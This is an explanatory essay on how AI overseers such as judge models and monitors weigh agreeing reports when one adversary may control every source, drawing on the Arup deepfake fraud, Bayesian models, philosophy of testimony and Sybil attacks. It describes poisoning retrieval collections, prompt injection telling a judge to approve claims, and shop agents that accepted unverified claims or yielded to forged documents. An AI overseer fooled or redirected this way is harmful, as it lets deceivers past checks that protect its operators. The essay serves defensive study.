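# How AI overseers treat agreement between sources that one adversary controls

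## When agreement between sources confirms a claim

Corroboration is the support a claim gets when another source reports the same thing. Courts and newsrooms have long relied on it, and AI systems that check claims can use it too. For example, a model that answers a question from web pages or reviews a request to spend money can look for a second source that agrees with the first. Agreement is strong evidence when the sources arrived at their reports separately, but weak evidence when one party wrote them all. A system that cannot distinguish these cases can be fooled by anyone who can repeat a claim across several sources.

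A fraud against Arup, a British design firm, depended on this difference. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office received an email in the name of the firm's UK-based chief financial officer. SC World reported that he suspected phishing (a message from an impostor who wants money or passwords) until he joined a group video call and saw what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. Everyone else on the call was an impersonation, according to the police statement in HKFP's *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). In the Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, the city's security secretary told legislators that the fraudsters had made the video beforehand from public clips, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued giving payment instructions by instant message. Police also mentioned one-to-one video calls, which The Standard's *HK's first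 deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* describes as another way to add credibility. The employee made 15 transfers, worth about US$25.6 million.

Prakash (2024) reports in *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* that the employee discovered the fraud after checking with the head office in the UK. The fraudsters had arranged the video call but not this check. Their email had led to the call and the call to the messages, so each apparent confirmation came from the party whose honesty was in doubt. The employee's reasoning was understandable, since emails are easy to forge and a video meeting had until recently been very hard to forge, but he was wrong about who was behind the meeting.

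### Overseers, sources and channels

An overseer is an AI system that decides whether to accept a claim or action proposed by someone else. It may be a judge model that grades answers, a monitor that watches for misbehaviour, or an approval gate that releases or withholds a payment. A source is whoever or whatever originates a report, such as a person, a website, a document, a sensor or another AI agent. A channel is a route by which reports reach the overseer, such as email, web search or a database. In the Arup fraud, a human employee did the overseer's job and received reports from one source through at least three channels.

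Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents from an external collection and the model writes its answer from them. Anyone who can add documents to the collection can become a source, or appear to be several. Similarly, the overseer of an AI agent may read several records that the same agent wrote. Andon Labs, which deploys such agents in offices, acknowledges in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its oversight system often cannot verify whether an agent's messages are true.

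Sources are independent if their errors are unrelated once the truth of the claim is fixed. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Two good thermometers agree most of the time because both respond to the same temperature, and this doesn't make them dependent. They are dependent if something else also makes them agree, such as a shared calibration fault, which would make both wrong together.

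Agreement between sources can mislead even without an adversary. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, ran a small office shop with one version of Claude as shopkeeper and later gave it an AI manager. The manager was supposed to stop the shopkeeper from giving money away, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) attributes the two AIs' shared blind spots to their having the same underlying model. Approval from both is therefore weaker evidence that a decision is sound than approval from two unrelated reviewers.

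### Bayes' rule for reports that agree

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a claim after the evidence has come in, which is called the posterior. Let π be the probability of the claim beforehand. Suppose that each source asserts the claim with probability p if it is true and with probability 1−p if it is false, so that p measures how reliable a source is. If n independent sources all assert the claim, then

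posterior = πpⁿ / [πpⁿ + (1−π)(1−p)ⁿ]

Stated in odds, the rule is that each agreeing report multiplies the odds of the claim by p/(1−p). With p = 0.8 the multiplier is 4, so a claim that starts at even odds rises to 4 to 1 after one report, 16 to 1 after two, 64 to 1 after three and more than a million to 1 after ten.

Agreement between weak sources can be strong evidence if the sources are independent. When ten independent sources that are each right only 60% of the time agree on a claim, they move even odds to about 58 to 1. Corroboration is therefore attractive to an overseer that cannot inspect any single source closely. But a false assumption of independence can badly mislead the overseer, because nearly all the strength of the evidence comes from the exponent n, the number of sources, which is the one quantity an adversary can raise at will.

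### When one adversary may control every source

Now add a probability c that a single adversary controls all n sources and makes them assert the claim whether or not it is true. With probability 1−c the sources are free and independent, as before. If the claim is true, the overseer sees n agreeing reports either because free sources all got it right or because the adversary arranged it, and the probability of that is (1−c)pⁿ + c. If the claim is false, the corresponding probability is (1−c)(1−p)ⁿ + c. Bayes' rule then gives

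posterior = π[(1−c)pⁿ + c] / {π[(1−c)pⁿ + c] + (1−π)[(1−c)(1−p)ⁿ + c]}

The table sets π at 0.5 and p at 0.8, and compares the rule that takes independence for granted with three values of c.

| Agreeing reports | Independence taken for granted | c = 0.01 | c = 0.05 | c = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
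| 5 | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

With a 5% chance that one adversary controls the sources, the overseer's confidence in the claim rises from 0.5 to a peak of 0.90 after three agreeing reports, then falls with each further report. After ten reports it is 0.75, which is lower than after two but still well above where it started.

Even if the claim is true, ten honest sources of this quality will all assert it only about 11% of the time, whereas ten controlled sources always agree. The probability that one adversary controls the sources therefore rises from its initial 5% to 17% after three agreeing reports, 50% after ten and 90% after twenty. Reports from controlled sources carry no information about the claim, so as control becomes more likely, the probability of the claim falls back towards its prior.

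Agreement starts to count against the claim at the fourth report, because a fourth source is slightly more likely to agree if the claim is false than if it is true. Once three sources have agreed, the probability that a fourth will agree is 0.89 if the claim is false and 0.82 if it is true. If the claim is false, the adversary's control is a far more likely explanation for the first three reports than three independent mistakes, whereas if the claim is true, honest reporting explains them well enough.

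The decline is smaller when sources are more reliable, because unanimity among them is less surprising. At p = 0.9 and c = 0.05, confidence peaks at 0.94 and is still 0.88 after ten reports. At p = 0.6 and the same c, it peaks at only 0.70 and falls to 0.53 after ten reports, barely above even odds. But even if free sources never err, the posterior starting from even odds can never exceed 1/(1+c), which is about 0.95 for a 5% chance of control. An overseer that needs 99% certainty before it releases a payment therefore has to reduce c, because more agreement from sources that carry this risk cannot raise its confidence that far.

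Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues published the general form of this result in *Too good to be true* (2016). They were concerned more with accidents than with adversaries, and they use the term "hidden failure state" for a rare condition that makes every measurement come out the same way. One of their examples is the police identity parade. Drawing on experiments with mock witnesses, they estimated that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then supposed that 1% of parades are so badly run that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Under those assumptions, confidence in the suspect's guilt starts to fall after three unanimous identifications and never reaches 95%. Even if only one parade in ten thousand has the flaw, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three.

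Gunn and colleagues also connect the result with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant whom all 23 judges of the Sanhedrin condemned went free. The reason given in the Talmud, however, is that the court must delay sentencing in the hope of finding points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues also acknowledge that judges who deliberate together are not independent. The rule is therefore better taken as an illustration than as evidence that anyone had worked out the statistics.

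Their third example is closer to an overseer's position, because an opponent chooses the input. A common test for whether a number is prime accepts a composite number at most one time in four, so k repetitions should reduce the risk to 4⁻ᵏ. But a stray memory error could make the program accept everything. If p_f is the probability of such a fault, the chance of accepting a composite number is 4⁻ᵏ(1−p_f) + p_f. This is the false-claim term of the formula above, with p_f in place of c and one quarter in place of 1−p. For a machine that has run for a month, they estimate p_f at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. That is around 2⁸⁰ times the risk that designers had aimed for, and repeating the test does not reduce it.

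Engineers can measure how often memory errors occur, but with an adversary, c depends on what a deception would earn and how little a false source costs. It will therefore differ between a question about a film's release date and a request to move HK$200 million. Control is also more likely when the claim is false, since people with a true claim have less need to manufacture support for it. Gunn and colleagues analyse the equivalent case for laboratory tests on pottery and find that confidence settles at a level set by how often the fault accompanies each answer. If control is five times as likely behind a false claim as behind a true one, a prior of 0.5 ends up near 0.17 as agreeing reports accumulate, which makes the claim less credible than it was before any source reported.

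By the same calculation, if the overseer with ten agreeing reports and a posterior of 0.75 receives an eleventh agreeing report from the same set, the posterior falls to 0.72. If the eleventh report instead comes from an equally reliable source that the adversary cannot reach, the posterior rises to 0.92. The call to Arup's head office was a report from such a source, and it contradicted the others.

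Under the formula, the odds that a claim is true are much higher when nine of ten sources assert it and one denies it than when all ten assert it. The formula assumes that controlled sources all assert the claim, so a single denial rules out control, and the odds rise to more than 65,000 to 1. But an overseer should not build a rule on this, because an adversary who knows the rule will plant a dissenter, and the all-or-nothing assumption will no longer hold.

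### Errors that produce the same wrong answer

An overseer that accepts a false claim after reading several agreeing reports may have made any of three mistakes, each of which needs a different remedy.

An AI overseer may count copies as new evidence. A copy is a report derived from an earlier one, either word for word or reworded. It repeats the original whether the original was right or wrong, so ten reprints of one article with p = 0.8 justify a posterior of 0.80, the same as the article alone. Treating them as ten observations (double counting) gives more than 0.999. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Philosophers dispute how much a person who merely follows another witness can add to the evidence, but plain reprints add nothing.

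Collusion, in which sources that look separate coordinate on a claim without copying one another, is harder to catch. The email, the video call and the instant messages in the Arup case each contained something new, so software that removes duplicates would have kept all of them. An overseer cannot tell from the text alone that reports share an origin, so it has to estimate c from something else.

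The remaining possibility is that the overseer believed a single source without any check, so the additional reports made no difference. In the office shop, one member of staff told Claudius that an entire part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for its manager. Anthropic reports that Claudius accepted this without evidence, then announced that an employee had become the shop's chief executive. In terms of the formula, Claudius behaved as if p were close to 1 for whoever was speaking. Teaching it to spot shared origins would not have corrected this, because there was no corroboration to misjudge.

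Experiments can separate these mistakes if they vary one thing at a time. The overseer should first see one report alone, because if it already accepts the claim, the experiment can't show much about how it handles agreement. Adding a labelled copy should then not change its confidence, while adding a report from an independent source should raise it. The independent report is needed because an overseer that ignored every second source would pass all the tests with copies while discarding good evidence. A test for collusion must keep the wording fixed and change only the information about who controls the sources.

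Planted text can also work without persuading the overseer. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in material that a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data within a prompt. A document that orders a judge model to approve a claim therefore does not corroborate that claim, and an experiment that mixes such orders with ordinary false reports cannot show which caused the judge's errors.

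A later episode at a similar shop is hard to classify because it lacked such controls. In 2025 Anthropic gave *Wall Street Journal* reporters a version of the shop to test. Wilkins recounts in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that one reporter produced falsified documents in which the board suspended the AI manager's powers and halted all for-profit sales. The manager resisted at first and then gave way, and the shopkeeper made everything free again. This account is second-hand, and Anthropic's own does not mention the documents. If it is accurate, the manager may have treated several documents from one person as several pieces of evidence, or it may have given in to that person's insistence and would have done so after seeing a single page. Showing it only one page would have distinguished the two. In either case, checking with the board through a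 channel the reporter did not control would have exposed the forgery.

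## The guru and his followers: how philosophers count witnesses

A person who repeats someone else's claim is harder to assess than a reprinted article, because the person could have refused to repeat it. The recent philosophical debate about how much such agreement counts as evidence starts from Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which asks how a layperson should choose between two experts who contradict each other. One intuitive answer is to count how many other experts take each side.

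Against this, Goldman described a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, only because he believes it. A thousand such followers give an outsider no more reason to accept a claim than the guru alone does. He also thought that hearing a rumour from a second, third and fourth person does not make it more credible if the hearer knows that they all accepted it uncritically. One of his targets was a formal model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner (1981), in which people move their opinions towards those of everyone they respect at all, so a guru could strengthen his case just by recruiting more followers.

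### The argument in likelihoods

Goldman's proof uses the likelihood ratio, the factor by which evidence multiplies the odds of a claim: its probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Let H be the claim, G the guru's belief in it and F a follower's belief in it. The ratio for the two beliefs together is then a product of two factors:

P(G and F | H) / P(G and F | not-H) = [P(G | H) / P(G | not-H)] × [P(F | G and H) / P(F | G and not-H)]

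The factor in the first pair of brackets is how much the guru's belief alone shifts the odds, and the other factor is how much the follower's agreement shifts them further. A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so his factor is 1/1, and neither he nor any further blind follower changes the odds.

The follower need not always agree with the guru. If he adopts the guru's opinions 40% of the time, equally often when they are true and when they are false, his factor is 0.4/0.4, which is again 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) gives the example of a student who rolls a die in an exam and copies his neighbour's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. If the neighbour is good, the student will be right more often than not, but anyone who has seen the neighbour's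 answer learns nothing from the student's.

A follower's belief adds support only if he is more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The follower may have reached the belief without the guru's help, as a separate eyewitness or experimenter would. Or he may have listened to the guru's reasons, looked for objections the guru had missed, and agreed only after answering them.

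A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If every expert is right 80% of the time, a guru with a thousand blind followers multiplies the odds of his claim by 4, while two independent opponents multiply the odds against it by 16. A layperson who started at even odds should then favour the two opponents by 4 to 1. Goldman gives the example of creationists, who would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them, given how each group is known to form its beliefs.

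### Followers who choose whom to follow

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by how many people hold an opinion is often a bad idea, but argues that even wholly dependent opinions can add evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe his example of sensible people who believe a weather forecaster because they know her record. They may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. If so, their agreement is evidence that she deserves trust, even though they would have repeated whatever she forecast. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, finds this persuasive for climate science. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view from a few colleagues, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to believe.

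Some invented numbers show how far this reply goes. Suppose a hearer thinks a guru is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a quack, who is right half the time. If the hearer starts at even odds on a claim, the guru's word alone raises his confidence in it to 0.70. A follower then agrees with the guru. He never examines the claim, but he is a fair judge of gurus and follows experts 80% of the time and quacks 20% of the time. His agreement raises the hearer's confidence to 0.82, and a second follower who judged the guru separately raises it to 0.88.

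Coady is therefore right that a follower who would repeat anything his chosen guru said can still add evidence. But the followers can only help establish that the guru is an expert, and an expert is right 90% of the time, so no number of them can raise the hearer's confidence above 0.90. The followers add nothing if the hearer already knows that the guru is an expert, or if they choose gurus for their charm and charm is unrelated to expertise.

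This doesn't refute Goldman's proof, because followers of this kind meet his condition for adding support. The first follower agrees with the guru 59% of the time when the guru's claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false, because true claims come more often from experts and he is more likely to follow experts. According to Alves and Posselt, Coady objects that Goldman treats these probabilities as constant, although they are degrees of rational confidence and change with the hearer's evidence. This objection counts against Goldman's habit of classing people as followers and then discounting them, because the same person can be a non-discriminating reflector for a hearer who knows the guru well and a useful witness for one who doesn't.

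Coady extended the argument to rumours. He thinks a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads, because people tend not to pass on what they find implausible. Alexandra objects that what a group finds plausible may only reflect its prejudices, as when false stories that Jews murdered Christian children spread in medieval Europe. Alexandra accepts that people screen rumours well in some settings, citing research which found that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and become more so over time. Colleagues usually have a stake in whether such a rumour is true, several of them hold relevant information, and they know who among them is unreliable. Without such conditions, a rumour's spread may show only that people wanted to believe it.

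### Followers who check the answer

Jennifer Lackey, in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013), goes further than Coady. She argues that among people who are equally well informed and equally competent, one can depend completely on another and still add support. Her argument relies on distinguishing autonomous from non-autonomous dependence. An autonomous believer assesses the source's reliability, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what she already believes. A non-autonomous believer accepts the claim as a very young child accepts what its parents tell it. Lackey agrees that such a believer adds nothing, but she attributes this to the believer's irrationality rather than to the dependence.

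Barnett tests her argument on three students in a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, and Beth and Chad give the opposite one, but Chad has copied Beth. Beth is right five times in six, so the odds that her answer is correct, judged on her word alone, are 5 to 1. If Chad copied without checking, the odds stay at 5 to 1. If he checked the answer and had a 50% chance of finding and correcting a mistake, he was certain to agree with a correct answer but only half as likely to agree with a wrong one. His agreement then doubles the odds to 10 to 1, a probability of 0.91. If he had worked alone and been as reliable as Beth, the odds would have been 25 to 1, or 0.96.

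A careful enough copier's agreement would be stronger evidence than an independent student's. If Chad caught 90% of Beth's mistakes and never rejected a correct answer, his agreement would multiply the odds by 10, while that of an independent student of Beth's ability would multiply them by 5. But if he rejected correct answers as often as wrong ones, his agreement would add no evidence, however much thought he gave it, because judgment adds evidence only to the extent that it distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

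The same test applies to Lackey's other grounds for counting autonomous believers. Alves and Posselt present her view through a food analyst who accepts a colleague's finding that a pizza contained gluten. By asserting the finding herself, the analyst takes responsibility for it. An outsider should give this weight if the analyst would have been less likely to vouch for a false finding, but the responsibility itself is not evidence about the pizza.

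Barnett also considers a case in which Chad assesses Beth's general reliability but not her answer. If an observer doesn't know how that assessment turned out, Chad's agreement shows that it was favourable, which is Coady's point again. But the copying adds nothing if the observer already knows that Chad approved of Beth. His good opinion of her would have counted just as much if he had missed the exam.

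Lackey's appeal to irrationality fails in another of Barnett's examples, in which nobody is irrational or copies anyone else. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, and one woman judges it by the movement of its head. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Because the millions share a method, they make the same errors, even if they have never met. If they all say a chicken is male, an observer should therefore be 90% confident, the same as if only one of them had said so. If the woman then says it is female, the observer should be undecided.

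Barnett concludes that dependence is a matter of predictability, so one opinion depends completely on another if anyone who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty. This account works for the chickens but not for the student with the die, whose answer is unpredictable and still worthless. Goldman's ratio covers both cases, as well as one in which dependence helps. If two students have complementary strengths and never make the same mistake, they agree only when they are right, so their agreement settles the question. Agreement between two independent students of the same ability would leave some doubt.

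### Newspapers, witnesses and instruments

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the best-known example of agreement that adds no evidence in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), in which a man buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true. C. I. Lewis described the opposite case in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946). When several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same detailed story, together they can make it highly probable, although none of them could do so alone. Liars and bad observers can go wrong in many ways, so they are unlikely to arrive at the same false story by chance.

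The strength of this effect depends on how many false stories the witnesses could have told. Suppose each of two witnesses has a 20% chance of knowing who committed a crime and otherwise names one of 100 equally likely suspects at random. One witness's accusation makes the accused 21% likely to be guilty. If the other witness independently names the same person, the probability rises to 87%, but if the other witness merely repeats the first accusation, it stays at 21%.

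But having more suspects does not always help. Independent agreement between these witnesses gives a probability of 69% with two suspects, 58% with ten and 87% with a hundred. A longer list makes each suspect less likely to be guilty at the outset, but it also makes chance agreement rarer, and which effect is larger depends on the numbers. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen had claimed that the less probable a story was beforehand, the more probable agreement makes it. Erik Olsson showed in *Corroborating Testimony, Probability and Surprise* (2002) that the reverse is true in the most straightforward case, and that something like Cohen's claim holds only where the agreement would itself be surprising.

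These examples all suggest that a report from a new source is worth more than another report from the same one. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann found exceptions in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002). In a simple version of their model, an instrument works with probability r. A working instrument is always right. If the instrument is faulty, each reading is positive with probability a, regardless of the truth. Suppose r and a are both 0.2 and the hypothesis starts at even odds. One positive reading raises its probability to 0.69. A positive reading from a second instrument of the same kind raises it to 0.84, but a second positive reading from the same instrument raises it to 0.88.

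A faulty instrument would give two positive readings in a row only 4% of the time, so the repeated reading is good evidence that the instrument works, and a working instrument is never wrong. Repeating a reading is better than using a new instrument whenever (1−r)(1−a), the probability that an instrument is faulty and gives a negative reading, is greater than one half. With these numbers it is 0.64. If a were 0.5, it would be 0.4, and a new instrument would be better.

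The result also requires a faulty instrument's readings to be independent of one another. A gauge that sticks at its first reading will show it again, right or wrong, so a second look adds no more evidence than a second copy of the newspaper. Repetition also does not help if the faulty instrument always reads positive, as a source does when an adversary controls it. The guru's followers repeat his mistakes exactly, so the result does not apply to them.

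### Jurors who share one body of evidence

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, holds that if jurors vote independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Franz Dietrich and Christian List argued in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2004) that real juries don't satisfy the independence condition. Jurors did not see the crime, and they all respond to the same testimony and exhibits, which may be misleading.

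Dietrich and List therefore let the truth determine the evidence and the evidence determine the votes. Suppose that the evidence is misleading in 10% of trials and that each juror has a 70% chance of seeing which way it points. A single juror is then right 66% of the time. If 101 such jurors were independent in Condorcet's sense, the majority would be right in more than 99.9% of trials. In Dietrich and List's model, the majority almost always reads the evidence correctly, so it is right in 90% of trials, and a larger jury can do no better. More jurors can correct individual misreadings but not a forged document that all of them have read, so no number of votes could give a court 95% certainty.

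Unlike the guru's followers, jurors each add something at first, because a second juror may notice what the first overlooked. Further jurors add less and less as the chance that they have all misread the evidence shrinks, leaving only the chance that the evidence itself is wrong.

### People who count the same evidence twice

Experiments suggest that people often miss these distinctions. In four experiments reported in *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil gave participants several reports that agreed on a conclusion. For some participants the reports drew on separate primary sources, and for others they all drew on one. Both groups were about equally confident in the conclusion, even when they had just stated that a consensus from separate sources was more believable.

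This is weaker evidence of irrationality than it seems. Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes argued in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* (2022) that participants may have doubted whether the separate sources were really independent. When they made the independence clear, participants distinguished better between the two kinds of consensus. Coady's argument is another partial defence. A journalist who cites an expert has chosen that expert over others, so five articles that cite the same person may reflect five favourable judgments of her.

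Neither defence covers an experiment by Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann, in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants estimated an unknown quantity from numbers that four computers had drawn at random around it. In one version they saw the four numbers separately. In the other they saw the first computer's number and three messages, each the average of that number and one of the others. The experimenters explained how the messages were calculated, and the computers only took averages, without judging whom to trust.

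The four original numbers should get equal weight, and a participant could recover them with simple arithmetic. Someone who just averages the four messages gives the first number a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. For example, if the first number is 200 and the others are 100, the messages are 200, 150, 150 and 150. Their average is 162.5, while the original numbers average 125. Enke and Zimmermann found that many participants double counted in this way, though people differed widely. Most had the mathematical skill to avoid the mistake. Their main difficulty was noticing the problem, and directing their attention to the underlying numbers improved their estimates considerably.

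### Knowing who depends on whom

Enke and Zimmermann's participants at least knew how the messages were related. Goldman's argument requires this too, since he says that a hearer should disregard the followers if he knows, or has good reason to believe, that they depend on the guru. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, points out that the jury models also assume the analyst knows about the shared evidence. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, says explicitly that what to believe when two trusted experts disagree depends on what one knows about how their evidence is related.

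Philosophers disagree about what a hearer should assume without that knowledge. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat a factor as irrelevant until they have reason to think otherwise, which would let a layperson count each expert as independent by default. Goldman rejected this because people who work in the same field often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third person.

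If a hearer thinks it equally likely that Chad copied Beth blindly and that he worked alone, Chad's agreement should raise the hearer's confidence in Beth's answer from 0.83 to 0.89, rather than to the 0.96 that independence would justify. But the hearer needs other evidence to estimate the chance of copying, such as a seating plan or Chad's past conduct, because the two matching answers look the same in either case.

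## The Sybil attack, on identities and on evidence

Network engineers also face the problem of hidden dependence. In peer-to-peer systems, users' machines work together without a central server, and many of these systems store the same data or repeat the same calculation on several machines. A few faulty or hostile machines then do little harm, provided that the machines really belong to different participants. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examines what happens when one participant poses as many. The name comes from *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder.

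### Why a network cannot count its members

Douceur distinguishes entities, the actual participants, from identities, the names they use. A machine on the network can observe only identities, typically cryptographic keys, and a participant can generate any number of them. The machine can check whether two identities belong to different participants by consulting an authority it trusts, testing the identities itself, or relying on other identities to vouch for them.

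A test helps only if it demands more than one participant could do alone. Douceur considered tests of three scarce resources:

- **Communication.** The machine broadcasts a request and accepts only replies that arrive within a set time.
- **Storage.** It sends each identity a large block of unique data that cannot be compressed, then checks excerpts to see whether the identity still holds it.
- **Computation.** It sets each identity its own puzzle, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check.

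These tests measure the resources behind a set of identities, not the number of participants. The weakest honest participant must be able to pass, so an attacker with 50 times that participant's resources can pass 50 times and appear as 50 identities. In a large network, where some machines are far more powerful than others, this alone gives a well-equipped attacker many votes.

The timing of the tests matters even more, because if a machine tests newcomers one after another, an attacker can solve one puzzle, gain admission and reuse the same processor for the next. Even a weak attacker can then acquire any number of identities, so every identity would have to take the test at the same moment. A storage test is a partial exception, because the machine can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data and expel any identity that has discarded it. But this test ties up most of each participant's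 disk indefinitely, which leaves little room for useful work unless the test data is itself worth storing.

Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose a network admits anyone for whom five members vouch. Five attackers can join under their own names and then vouch for as many invented members as they like. A single attacker with six times the resources of the weakest member can do the same. Even an attacker with minimal resources can exploit members who run their tests at different times. In a network of 1,000 honest members, he can present one identity to five of them, a new identity to the next five, and so on, until he has 200 identities, each with five honest members vouching for it. Three such attackers would hold 600 of the network's 1,600 identities.

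Douceur concludes that a network without a central authority can prevent the attack only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all the identities simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of faulty participants in the whole system. He argues that no large network can meet these conditions. In his model, every message arrives and nobody can flood the network, so the attack should be harder to prevent in real networks.

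A network may implicitly depend on a central authority. One storage system identified machines partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on the organisation that allocates those addresses. Douceur warned that an unrelated change, such as a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, could undermine this protection. An AI overseer that counts agreeing websites by domain name relies on the domain registration system in the same way. Although each domain name has only one owner, the system allows an owner to register many names.

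### How cheap voters defeat a voting threshold

Many systems tolerate hostile participants as long as their share stays below a threshold. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) gives the best-known threshold. Generals surrounding a city exchange messages to agree on a plan, but some are traitors who may tell different colleagues different things. With only oral messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two thirds of the total. With three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor can prevent agreement. A lieutenant who hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from the other lieutenant that the order was "retreat", cannot tell which of them is lying.

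The guarantee assumes that whoever receives a message knows who sent it. Ten generals can withstand three traitors. But if one traitor among the ten enrols under five names, the list has fourteen names. Fourteen generals can withstand only four traitors, so he has broken the guarantee. With ten names, his names would outnumber the nine loyal generals. Lamport and colleagues also show that unforgeable signatures allow the loyal generals to agree however many traitors there are. However, a signature shows which name a message came from, not whether two names belong to the same person.

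A stricter threshold does not help. *Permissionless Consensus* (2023) proves that when participants can create unlimited identities and the system does not tie influence to a scarce resource, no protocol can guarantee agreement if any share of participants, however small, is hostile. The proof relies on honest participants being unable to tell different situations apart. Suppose ten participants appear under eighteen identities, nine reporting 0 and nine reporting 1, and all eighteen seem to follow the rules. One honest participant holds 0, eight hold 1, and the tenth participant is an attacker who runs the other nine identities.

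The honest participant who holds 0 cannot rule out that every honest participant holds 0 and that one attacker runs all the identities reporting 1. A sound protocol would then have to settle on 0, so he does. The eight honest participants who hold 1 cannot rule out that every honest participant holds 1 and that two attackers run all the identities reporting 0, so they settle on 1. The honest participants therefore disagree, whatever protocol they use. A larger network is no safer, because the same construction works with one or two attackers among a million participants.

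Public blockchains avoid this result by tying influence to something scarce. In Bitcoin, for example, influence depends on computing power, so an attacker with a tenth of the network's computing power has about a tenth of the influence, however many names he uses. These systems don't count participants, and a rich attacker still has more influence than a poor one.

Another response is to design a voting rule that extra votes cannot influence. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows how restrictive such a rule must be. It considers rules under which no voter ever gains by repeating a vote or by staying away. Suppose adding a duplicate of an existing vote changed the result. If people with that preference liked the new result better, one of them could gain by repeating the vote. If they liked the old result better, an honest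 voter who cast the additional vote would have done better to stay away. Neither is possible under these rules, so the duplicate cannot change the result.

A thousand votes for A and one for B must therefore produce the same result as one vote for each. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no deterministic rule can meet both requirements and also treat the options alike. They also describe an earlier theorem by Vincent Conitzer about rules that use chance and resist every kind of extra vote. The most responsive of these rules draws two options at random and adopts the one that every voter prefers, or picks between the two by coin toss if the voters are not unanimous.

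An overseer that followed such a rule would consider which answers its sources gave, but not how many sources gave each one. It would be safe from fake sources, but it would also lose the strong evidence that many weak independent sources can provide. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) point out that the earlier results assume extra votes are free, and they examine what changes if votes have a cost. Fake websites and accounts cost something, but often very little compared with what a deception could earn.

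### Reports that add no information

Even a perfect check on identities would not reveal how much agreement is worth, because ten journalists with verified names may all have relied on one press release. Bara therefore extends the idea of a Sybil attack from participants to evidence. An epistemic Sybil is a report that adds no information about the truth, given the reports that the overseer already holds. If Θ is the truth, R the reports already held and Z the new report, the definition is

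I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Here I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows R. It is zero when, given R, the probability of each possible new report is the same whatever the truth is. This generalises Goldman's point about the guru's blind followers.

The definition does not depend on who wrote the report, how it is worded or whether anyone meant to deceive. An honest summary of a document is an epistemic Sybil if the overseer has already taken the document fully into account, though the same summary would be informative to an overseer who had not seen the document. Barnett's student who copies an answer but catches half of its author's mistakes is not an epistemic Sybil.

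Bara also applies the data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory. The reports that people or machines derive from a document cannot together contain more information about the truth than the document does, however many reports there are. This holds only if nothing else goes into the reports. An AI model that paraphrases a document may use what it learned in training to correct an error, and the paraphrase then contains evidence that the document did not.

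### Why the reports cannot show who copied

Bara's central result is that an overseer cannot, in general, recognise an epistemic Sybil from the reports alone. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and two sources, each right 70% of the time, both assert it.

If one source copied the other, it was certain to agree, so its agreement adds no evidence and the overseer's confidence should be 0.70. If the sources are independent, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the overseer's confidence should be 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845.

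In both cases, the overseer sees two sources of known accuracy that agree. A rule that uses only this information must give the same answer in both cases, so it cannot be right in both. The best compromise is the midpoint, 0.772, which is off by about 0.072 in each case. Any other answer is further off in one case, and choosing at random does no better on average.

The unavoidable error grows as more sources agree. Five agreeing sources of the same accuracy justify a confidence of 0.986 if they are independent, but only 0.70 if four of them copied the fifth. The best compromise between these two values is off by 0.143 in either case.

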